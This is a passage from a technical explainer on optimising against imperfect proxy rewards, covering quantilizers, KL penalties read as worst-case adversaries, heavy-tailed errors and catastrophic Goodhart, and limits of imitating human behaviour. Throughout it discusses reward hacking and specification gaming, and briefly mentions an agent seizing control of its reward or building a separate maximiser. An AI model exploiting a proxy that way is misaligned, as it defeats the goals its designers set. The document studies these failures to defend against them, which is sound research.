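In the three-action example, the reference policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 3. If $e=0.05$, the adversary can overrate A by 0.056, B by 0.56 or C by 5. Errors on C add little to the average error because the reference policy rarely takes C. Always choosing C guarantees only 3 − 5 = −2, while following the reference policy guarantees 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

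### Why the best response is a quantilizer

If a policy makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference policy does, it loses at most $e/q$. This bound is the same for all such policies, so the planner can pick the one with the highest average proxy score. That policy gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the top fraction $q$ of reference behaviour.

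With $q=0.1$, the cap is ten times the reference probability. C gets probability 0.1, B gets the remaining 0.9, and A gets none. The average proxy score is 1.2 and the worst-case loss is 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.70. B and C both have a density ratio of 10, so the adversary does equal damage by overrating either. Always choosing B would guarantee only 0.44.

| $q$ | Probability of A, B, C | Average proxy score | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed true reward |
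|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.02 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The guarantee is highest at $q = 0.1$. Between 0.01 and 0.1 it is $1-0.03/q$, which rises with $q$, and from 0.1 to 1 it is $0.07/q$, which falls. In general, increasing $q$ raises the guarantee as long as the next action's proxy score is higher than the current guarantee. This is true of B, which scores 1, but not of A, which scores 0.

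Taylor also lets the planner do nothing, which is worth 0. The planner should act only if the best quantilizer has a positive guarantee, which in the example means $e$ is below 0.12. If $e$ is below 0.02, the proxy is accurate enough that the planner should always choose C. If $e$ is above 0.12, the planner should do nothing, though the reference policy would be its best choice if it had to act. This assumes that the planner knows what doing nothing is worth.

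A quantilizer also guarantees, even when $e$ is unknown, that it causes on average at most $1/q$ times as much of any harm the proxy leaves out as the reference policy does. That is 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. Any policy that exceeds the cap on some action breaks this guarantee, because that action might cause all the harm. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, concludes that the method suits cases where designers can specify a safe policy but know almost nothing about the possible harm.

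### When the proxy can also be too low

Taylor's bound counts overestimates and underestimates separately, so they can't cancel. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, limits only the net error. Under this weaker limit, the adversary can overrate one action further by underrating another.

Suppose A is really worth 100, although the proxy scores it 0, and C is really worth −9,002. Under the reference policy, the underestimate of A averages 90 and the overestimate of C averages 90.05, so the net error is still 0.05. The reference policy still earns 0.07. But the quantilizer with $q=0.1$ never picks A and picks C ten times as often, so it earns about −899. The adversary could use larger numbers, so this quantilizer has no guarantee.

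Carey proves that the best policy depends on which errors are possible. The table shows the results of applying the theorems to the example, with a net error of at most 0.05 in every case.

| Errors the adversary may use | Policy with the best guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates of any size, no underestimates | Quantilizer with $q=0.1$ | 0.70 |
| Overestimates of at most 2, underestimates of any size | Always choose C | 1 |
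| Overestimates and underestimates of any size | Imitate the reference policy | 0.07 |

In the middle row, the quantilizer could earn as little as −0.8. If the adversary could overrate actions by 4 instead of 2, always choosing C would guarantee only −1, and imitation would be best there too.

If the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to $u$, the guarantee for $q=0.1$ falls to $0.70-9u$. Even a small $u$ of 0.07 lowers it to 0.07, the same as for imitation.

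To get Taylor's bound, the designers therefore have to compare the proxy score with the true reward for each action and average the sizes of the gaps. If they compare only the average proxy score with the average true reward, they learn just the net error.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. This could be true of many human actions if we count all their distant consequences. Their average effect might look harmless because large benefits offset large harms, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. Taylor's assumptions are more plausible for a limited task, where people have either written down what matters or shown it in their behaviour, and where doing somewhat better than they do is enough.

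### Choosing q from evidence

If designers know $e$, they can calculate $q$ as above. Otherwise, they may choose a $q$ that is too large, which lets in mediocre actions, or too small, which may leave mostly overrated ones. Sampling instead from all actions whose scores are within, say, 10% of the maximum doesn't avoid this problem, since only C qualifies in the example.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposes getting the limit from a generalisation bound, a standard tool for showing that a trained model will also work on new data from the same source. In this proposal, which Gillen calls soft optimisation, the system learns a probability distribution $\phi$ over the true value $V(\pi)$ of each policy $\pi$, instead of a single score. Designers then test it on policies drawn from a reference distribution $\gamma$, such as a model of human behaviour, and establish that

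$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\gamma}\big[-\log\phi(V(\pi)\mid\pi)\big]\;\le\; B.$$

The left side is large when the true values are often ones the system considered unlikely. Adding a constant makes this measure of surprise non-negative, so the density-ratio argument applies to it. If the shifted average is at most 0.5 under the reference distribution, it is at most 5 under any distribution that makes no policy more than ten times as likely. The system considers every possible true reward that satisfies this limit and chooses the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case. Better evidence rules out more of these rewards, so the system can optimise harder.

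The result is often a quantilizer, but not always. Gillen found cases where the best choice leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too uncertain. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* similarly suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth. Under Taylor's bound, this range can only lower the guarantee, because it gives up proxy score without reducing the largest density ratio. It makes sense only if designers have reason to think errors are worse at the top.

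Provable bounds can also be very loose, as Kurtz and van Parys warned. Gillen cites a bound that guarantees a handwritten-digit classifier an error rate of at most about 16%, when its estimated rate is 1.8%. In the three-action example, if the real error were 0.015, always choosing C would guarantee 1.5. But if designers could only prove a similarly loose limit of 0.135, nine times the real error, the planner would do nothing.

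*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a critical forum post, doubts that useful bounds on the hidden cost exist. Taylor's guarantee requires a limit only on the average hidden cost under the reference policy, not on the cost of each action, as a commenter on the post claims. But rare disasters can dominate that average, and a test on ordinary behaviour may never include one.

Like Armstrong, a team at the part-time research programme AI Safety Camp concluded in 2023 that a system with accurate beliefs about the true reward should simply maximise expected reward. In one of their examples, the expected true value was highest at a modest proxy score, so a planner that knew this could pick an action with that score without randomising.

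When they gave the planner imperfect beliefs, the actions with the highest estimates were again disappointing. They therefore saw soft optimisation as a possible defence against wrong beliefs, but left experiments comparing it with ordinary maximisation for later work.

### Harm already present in the reference policy

A quantilizer can multiply the reference policy's harm by up to $1/q$. If one reference action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes a disastrous action with probability at most 1 in 1,000. With $q=0.001$, the limit is 1 in 10. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if all the disastrous actions score in the top fraction $q$, but a faulty proxy is likely to overrate such actions.

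*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a simple case in which an agent sees inflated rewards in a few corrupt states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of them are corrupt. The agent then has at least a 95% chance of getting a true reward of 0.9 or more, whereas a maximiser might choose a corrupt state. The agent does well on average as long as corrupt states are rare.

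A quantilizer needs a good reference policy as well as randomisation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution among the decision rules it analyses. A uniform distribution gives a bizarre action the same weight as an ordinary one, so it contains no information about which actions people have found safe.

Designers could use a language model trained on human writing as the reference policy. The system would sample answers from it, score them with a reward model and discard those below the chosen percentile. One reader of *explained simply quantilizers* worried that a clever system could fill the list of candidates with thousands of slight variations on one dangerous action. That wouldn't help it here, because the language model supplies the candidates and the variations would share whatever small probability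 people give to that kind of action.

The language model might be unsafe, though. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of asking one to write as a good and extremely capable person. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Selecting for unusually impressive answers makes such imitations more likely. One reply was that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the selection, and that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of human behaviour.

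Human behaviour can also be safe for reasons that the record doesn't show. If doctors prescribe a risky drug only after a blood test, a system that copies how often they prescribe it but ignores the test will harm patients. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that, because of causal Goodhart, we need to know what would happen if someone acted on a proxy before we can trust it.

### Repeated decisions

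Quantilizing many decisions separately is much riskier than quantilizing them together. Taylor illustrates this with two games, in each of which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The reference policy picks both numbers uniformly. If the planner quantilizes the pair of choices with $q=0.125$, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the reference policy. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always above 0.875, and such pairs become 64 times as likely. Over 20 separate decisions, even $q=0.5$ can make a sequence about a million times as likely.

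The lower limit of $1/q$ still holds if the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions. Taylor shows how that assumption can fail. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. Another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy, but a particular sequence of trades could launch a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce that sequence, but a policy that did produce it would pass a test that only adds up the harm from each trade.

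The planner can avoid the problem by quantilizing whole plans. It doesn't have to write out a complete plan in advance. Gillen notes that it can instead sample each action given the ones before it, as long as the probabilities come from the quantilized distribution over complete plans.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, extended Taylor's argument to sequential decisions in which the hidden penalty depends on the state. The best policy then maximises

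$$J(\pi,\tilde R)\;-\;e\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)},$$

where the occupancy measure now counts visits to states instead of state-action pairs. The planner can't set these frequencies freely, since it has to pass through some states to reach others, so the solution is no longer a simple top fraction. Kosoy proved that a computer can find it in polynomial time, which makes the problem not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. In the trading example, this would protect against the dangerous program only if the description of the state included the recorded file.

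### Would a quantilizer turn itself into a maximiser?

The forum post *infrafunctions and robust optimization* argues that an agent can strictly prefer to randomise if it cares about the worst case over a set of utility functions. In our example, the mixture of B and C guarantees 0.70 and the best single action guarantees 0.44, so the agent would lower its guaranteed score by rewriting its code to remove the randomness. If an agent has a single utility function and randomises among actions it ranks differently, it does have a reason to rewrite its code, because always taking the best action would raise its expected score.

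A quantilizer might still build a separate maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that it will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the reference policy. A commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* agrees that the danger disappears if Taylor's error bound holds, since any plan to build a harmful maximiser must then be very improbable under the reference policy. But the commenter thinks this assumes the hard part, which is getting the bound to hold. A simple reference distribution may not distinguish plans that create optimisers from other plans, and such plans could make up most of the top fraction.

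### What caution costs

The cap on density ratios limits good actions as much as bad ones. Suppose only one reference plan in a million solves a hard scientific problem. A quantilizer with $q=0.001$ finds a solution at most once in 1,000 attempts. Solving the problem reliably would take a $q$ of about one in a million, which would guarantee only that harm is at most a million times as common as under the reference policy. The main complaint in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than its reference policy.

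Sampling also takes a lot of computing power. To select the best thousandth of answers, the system has to generate about 1,000 of them, which halves the options only about ten times. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that the same computing power would probably achieve more if developers used it for a larger model. A commenter proposes training another model on the selected answers, so that the system has to do the search only once. Developers could also repeat this to raise the standard gradually, but three rounds at $q=0.1$ can make an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was originally.

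Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recorded human play as the reference. In a driving game, the true goal was to get a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In a walking task, the true reward combined the distance covered with the time before the walker fell, and the proxy was how far the walker leaned forward at the ankle. In a pinball game, players could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true reward was the game score minus a penalty for doing this. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human games with the highest proxy scores.

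Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the walker leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these maximisers in every game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human games. In the walking task, imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating every game, but imitating larger fractions made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The pinball result was surprising because Taylor's guarantee applied to that game, the only one of the three in which the proxy could never be lower than the true reward.

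The guarantee assumes that the system can sample exactly from the top fraction, but these quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings. Selection reduced the 380 pinball games to only 38 for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$, which may be partly why it did worse than a network that imitated all of them.

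## Why a penalty for leaving a reference policy amounts to an adversary

A quantilizer has a hard cap on how much more often it may take an action than the reference policy does. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually set no such cap. They let the model move any distance from the reference policy and subtract a penalty that grows with the distance. For a single decision, the system maximises

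$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\tilde R(a)\;-\;\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. This objective contains no uncertainty set and no opponent. Even so, Brekelmans and colleagues prove that maximising it is the same as planning for the worst case over a particular set of rewards.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

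At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the objective. This means that $\tilde R(a)-\tau\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$ must be the same for every action. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\tau}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

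In the three-action example with $\tau=1$, we multiply the reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 by 1, 2.72 and 20.1 and rescale them to sum to one, which gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. This policy has an average proxy score of 0.63 and a KL divergence of 0.33, so the objective is 0.30. Halving the penalty would raise the probability of C to 0.72, and tripling it would lower it to 0.03.

### From the penalty to the adversary

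Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward of action $a$, with a negative value meaning an increase. The proof uses convex duality. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so its height at any point equals that of the highest tangent there. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, and each of its tangents corresponds to one choice of $\Delta$:

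$$\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\max_{\Delta}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\tau\Big(\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}-1\Big)\Big\}.$$

To check this, set the derivative with respect to each $\Delta(a)$ to zero. The result is $\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$, or

$$\Delta(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

With this choice the last bracket is zero, because the policy's probabilities sum to one, and the remaining term is exactly the penalty.

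Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the original problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_\Delta\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\big[\tilde R(a)-\Delta(a)\big]+\tau\Big(\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}-1\Big)\Big\}.$$

The adversary lowers the agent's reward through the first term and incurs a penalty for doing so through the second. Ortega and Lee (2014) derived this game for single decisions in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, where the adversary is imaginary and its penalty is exponential.

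Brekelmans and colleagues turned the price into a limit. The adversary's best choice makes the payment exactly zero, and they proved that forbidding all changes with a positive payment doesn't alter the result. The uncertainty set therefore consists of every reward $\tilde R-\Delta$ for which

$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\;\le\;1.$$

If the true reward $R$ is in this set, then any policy satisfies

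$$\sum_a\pi(a)R(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(a)\tilde R(a)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

So the value of the penalised objective is also a guaranteed true reward. The next table shows the adversary's best response to the optimal policy in the example.

| Action | Reference probability | Optimal policy | Proxy score | Adversary's change | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
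| B | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3 | −2.70 | 0.30 |

All three altered rewards are 0.30, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ortega and Lee showed that this always happens at the optimum, and compared it to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy leaves the other indifferent. If the agent moved more probability to C, the adversary would lower C's reward further.

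The adversary also raises the reward of A, because under the limit it must offset every decrease with an increase somewhere else. If it left A and B alone, the sum would be $0.99+0.01\,e^{\Delta(C)}$, which exceeds 1 if it lowers C at all. Raising A is the way to make room that helps the agent least, since the agent takes A less often than the reference policy does.

The adversary can lower A's reward by at most 0.11, B's by 2.41 and C's by 4.61, even if it raises the other two rewards without limit. Each limit is the KL divergence from the reference policy of the policy that always takes that action. Always choosing C therefore guarantees only 3 − 4.61 = −1.61.

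### Longer tasks and other penalties

In tasks with many steps, the penalty is usually the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the agent's policy and the reference policy, averaged over the states the agent visits. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary must then respect the limit in each state separately. At the optimum, the agent is still indifferent between actions when we count each action's future value as well as its altered immediate reward.

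A grid world illustrates this. An agent gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square just before the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for turning towards the water. When the penalty is weak, the agent nearly always takes the direct route and is protected only against a weak adversary.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend this result to any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure. Such objectives include ordinary reward minus a convex penalty, imitation of an expert, and exploration with no reward. For each of them, the best policy is also optimal under some worst-case reward, which an adversary chooses subject to a penalty that depends on the objective.

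Being optimal under the worst-case reward doesn't always distinguish one policy from another. In our example, that reward is 0.30 for every action, so every policy is optimal under it, including the one that always takes C. The useful part of the result is the guarantee, which depends on the rewards in the set.

An older practice is to reward the agent for acting randomly by adding a bonus for the entropy of its policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this too is equivalent to a game against an adversary who alters the reward. They also proved a form of robustness to changes in the environment, although this guarantee requires training on a more pessimistic reward. In one experiment, they trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle in the way. A robot trained with the bonus often went around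 the obstacle because it had learned many routes, while one trained without the bonus almost always hit it.

For a fixed number of actions, an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy only by a constant. Both lead to the same behaviour, but Eysenbach and Levine's set has no reference probabilities in it. In their version the limit for three actions would be

$$e^{\Delta(A)/\tau}+e^{\Delta(B)/\tau}+e^{\Delta(C)/\tau}\le 1.$$

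If all the rewards are unchanged, the left side is 3, so the proxy itself is not in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the adversary's best response is then only to raise rewards, and that a stronger bonus can appear to make the policy less robust. Including the uniform reference policy divides each term by three and removes both problems. So the same behaviour can come with a useful guarantee or an almost useless one, depending on how we write the objective.

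### If almost every penalty has an adversary, what does this one add?

In a reply to Gillen's post on soft optimisation, a commenter objected that almost any reasonable penalty is optimal for some worst-case problem, and gave the KL penalty as an example. If so, finding the adversary behind a penalty is no evidence that the penalty is good, and we should instead ask which penalties correspond to the worst cases we want to guard against. Gillen agreed, and said the post's contribution was to argue for one particular worst-case problem, with a limit that designers can measure instead of guessing.

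The objection is right. Husain and colleagues' theorem covers so many objectives that having an adversary doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. Ortega and Lee go further and note that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises.

The KL penalty also has an interpretation with no adversary. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the optimal policy is a posterior distribution, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{\tilde R/\tau}$ as the strength of the evidence for each action. In the example, C's proxy score counts as evidence favouring it over A by about 20 to 1. Someone who trusts the proxy completely could adopt this reading and choose the same policy as someone who guards against an adversarially chosen reward.

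The adversarial reading is informative only if the set of errors it implies resembles the errors designers expect. The table compares four policies under the KL adversary with $\tau=1$ and under Taylor's adversary, which can choose any errors whose average size under the reference policy is at most 0.05.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Guarantee against the KL adversary | Guarantee against Taylor's adversary |
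|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| KL optimum, $\tau=1$ | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 1.2 | −1.10 | 0.70 |
| Always choose C | 3 | −1.61 | −2 |

The KL optimum is the best possible policy against its own adversary, but against Taylor's it is worse than imitating the reference policy. The reverse is true of the quantilizer. Changing $\tau$, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, hardly helps. At any $\tau$, the resulting policy guarantees at most 0.07 against Taylor's adversary, because it always raises the probability of C by a larger factor than that of B, and the adversary puts all the error on C.

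Neither policy is better in general. A designer who has measured the average size of the proxy's errors has a reason to use a quantilizer. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty from a different measurement, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. To justify a KL penalty in the same way, a designer would need evidence for the limit on $\Delta$ given above.

### Which errors does the KL set contain?

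The average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so that limit implies $\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\Delta(a)\le 0$ for every reward in the set. The reference policy therefore earns, on average, at least as much true reward as proxy reward. Errors that average zero under the reference policy satisfy this inequality, but they break the limit unless they are all zero.

Suppose the true rewards of B and C were 0.30, the values the adversary would choose, but the true reward of A were still 0. The KL optimum would then earn only 0.10, a third of the guaranteed amount. The guarantee does not apply because this true reward lies outside the set, even though it is no lower than the adversary's altered reward for B and C.

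The guarantee requires the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ under the reference policy to be at most 1, where $X$ is the proxy's error. If the average is larger, say $e^{c/\tau}$, subtracting an allowance of $c$ from the guarantee makes it valid again. For normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the allowance is $c = \sigma^2/(2\tau)$.

Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and both standard normal under the reference policy, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. With $\tau=1$, the KL optimum raises the average proxy score by 2, half from true reward and half from error. The KL divergence is 1 and the allowance is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain in true reward is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The actual gain is 1, so the KL penalty gives a cautious but meaningful bound in this case.

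The set also limits the size of errors on rare actions. The proxy can overrate at most a fraction $e^{-x/\tau}$ of reference behaviour by $x$ or more. With $\tau=1$, that is at most 0.7% by 5 or more, and at most 0.005% by 10 or more. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the KL adversary could lower its reward by at most 13.8, while Taylor's adversary could lower it by 50,000.

A KL penalty is therefore a sensible defence if large errors are exponentially rare. Otherwise, the penalty lets the policy take rare actions far too often.

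### What happens when errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy's error $X$ has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ is infinite for every $\tau$. The true reward is then outside the adversary's set for every penalty strength and every finite allowance.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve an average proxy reward as high as we like while their KL divergence from the reference policy is as small as we like. We can construct one by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities of outcomes on each side of the threshold unchanged. Since those scores are all above $t$, the average rises by at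 least about $c$, however rarely the policy gets them.

The next table shows this for $c=10$. The reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ in the power-law column and $e^{-t}$ in the exponential column.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost with a power law | KL cost with an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

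With the power law, the average proxy score rises by about 15 in both rows, and the penalty falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. With the exponential, the score rises by about 10 and the penalty is also about 10, so aiming for more extreme scores gives the policy no advantage.

A small KL divergence also limits how much true reward can improve, if true reward has light tails. If it is standard normal under the reference policy, a divergence of 0.0003 allows a change of at most 0.024. The policy in the last row therefore gains 15 points of proxy reward and almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although true reward need not fall below its starting level. They also extended the result to language models, which generate text one token at a time and get a reward for the finished text.

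These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward might rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as some developers do. Once the average proxy score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and reduce the divergence by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

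Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. Developers commonly do this for Atari games, where they clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can create a new error if the true reward has heavy tails, as profits from trading shares do. An agent rewarded with clipped profits would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

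### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but these matter less because no developer would use a random token generator as a reference policy.

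Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's ordinary output, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Picking the best of 1,000 ordinary answers has a divergence of 5.9.

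This is good evidence that these models had no low-penalty exploits of the kind the theorem describes. The evidence about their errors is indirect, because the researchers could observe only the proxy scores. They think it possible but unlikely that a light-tailed score contains a heavy-tailed error. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

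Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues had found overoptimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the true reward and the error aren't independent, and the answers the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad.

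In a variant of the normal example, the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. With $\tau=1$, the KL optimum raises the average proxy score by 2 and lowers the average true reward by 0.5. The allowance is now 2, so the guarantee falls to −1, which correctly leaves open the possibility that the policy is worse than the reference policy. A stronger penalty reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

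### When the reference policy is only a model of people

The analysis so far takes the reference policy as given. For language models, it is usually a network that has learned to predict human text, but the policy that people have found safe is the humans' own. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty can fail because these two policies differ.

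Training a good imitator makes the divergence from the humans to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the new policy to the imitator small. But KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance, so these two facts don't imply that the new policy is close to the humans. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1% to an action the humans would never take, and otherwise matches them. The divergence from the humans to the imitator is only about 0.01. A new policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, yet the divergence from that policy to the humans is infinite.

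The adversary can lower an action's reward by at most $\tau\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. If the reference probability were zero, this limit would be infinite, and the agent would never take the action. Once the imitator gives the action some probability, the limit is finite, and the agent will take the action despite the penalty if the proxy reward is high enough.

An imitator has good reason to be unsure in new situations, where it hasn't seen what people would do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable rule that people might be following and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. For each rule, another matches it until some event first happens, then maximises the agent's reward. Since the event has never happened, both rules fit the past data equally well, and the second has less weight only because its program is longer.

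If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the imitator gives reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-100}$. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats after the event, however many actions it takes. Over 10,000 actions, that averages less than 0.007 nats per action.

The extra instructions can be short if the event is easy to describe and the agent's goal is simple, such as adding up its rewards. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but it helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the problem facing makers of self-driving cars, who keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

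The theorem shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward can be close to the imitator. To conclude that such a policy is harmful, Cohen and colleagues add the assumption that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward. They also assume an ideal imitator that nobody could build. They tested whether the argument applies in practice by fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty, using Mixtral, a strong open model at the time, as the imitator. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that it doesn't confirm their claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

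Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities instead of their ratios, and find it much worse even with a perfect imitator. A limit of 0.1 on the largest difference in probability would let an agent cause a disaster one time in ten, even if the reference policy never did.

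They propose instead an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, so it doesn't have to give meaningful probability to actions the human might never take. They sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory, a KL penalty for leaving this imitator would avoid the problem. But the ideal version requires far too much computation, and in 2024 they had no approximation good enough to test.

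## Robust policies for proxies that correlate with the true reward

The guarantee behind a KL penalty depends on an exponential average of the proxy's errors, which is hard for designers to measure. Overall agreement between the proxy and the true reward seems easier to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues measure this agreement by the angle between the two reward functions, while Laidlaw and colleagues use their correlation under the reference policy. Either number defines an uncertainty set, and the planner can look for a policy that does well under every reward in it.

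### The geometry of overoptimisation

A policy's visit frequencies, one for each state-action pair, give the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomise. A reward function is a vector in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the vector's direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two reward vectors after removing any part that can't affect how policies rank. This angle is zero if and only if both rewards rank all policies the same way.

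In the three-action example, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. Suppose training starts in the middle, where each action has a probability of one third, and always changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The policy moves parallel to the proxy's arrow until it reaches the edge of the triangle, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. A's probability can't fall any further, so the policy can then raise the proxy only by moving along the edge towards C, at 49° to the proxy's arrow.

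If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward must rise before this turn, but it may fall afterwards. For example, if the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.5, the angle is 71°. The average true reward then rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and falls back to 0.50.

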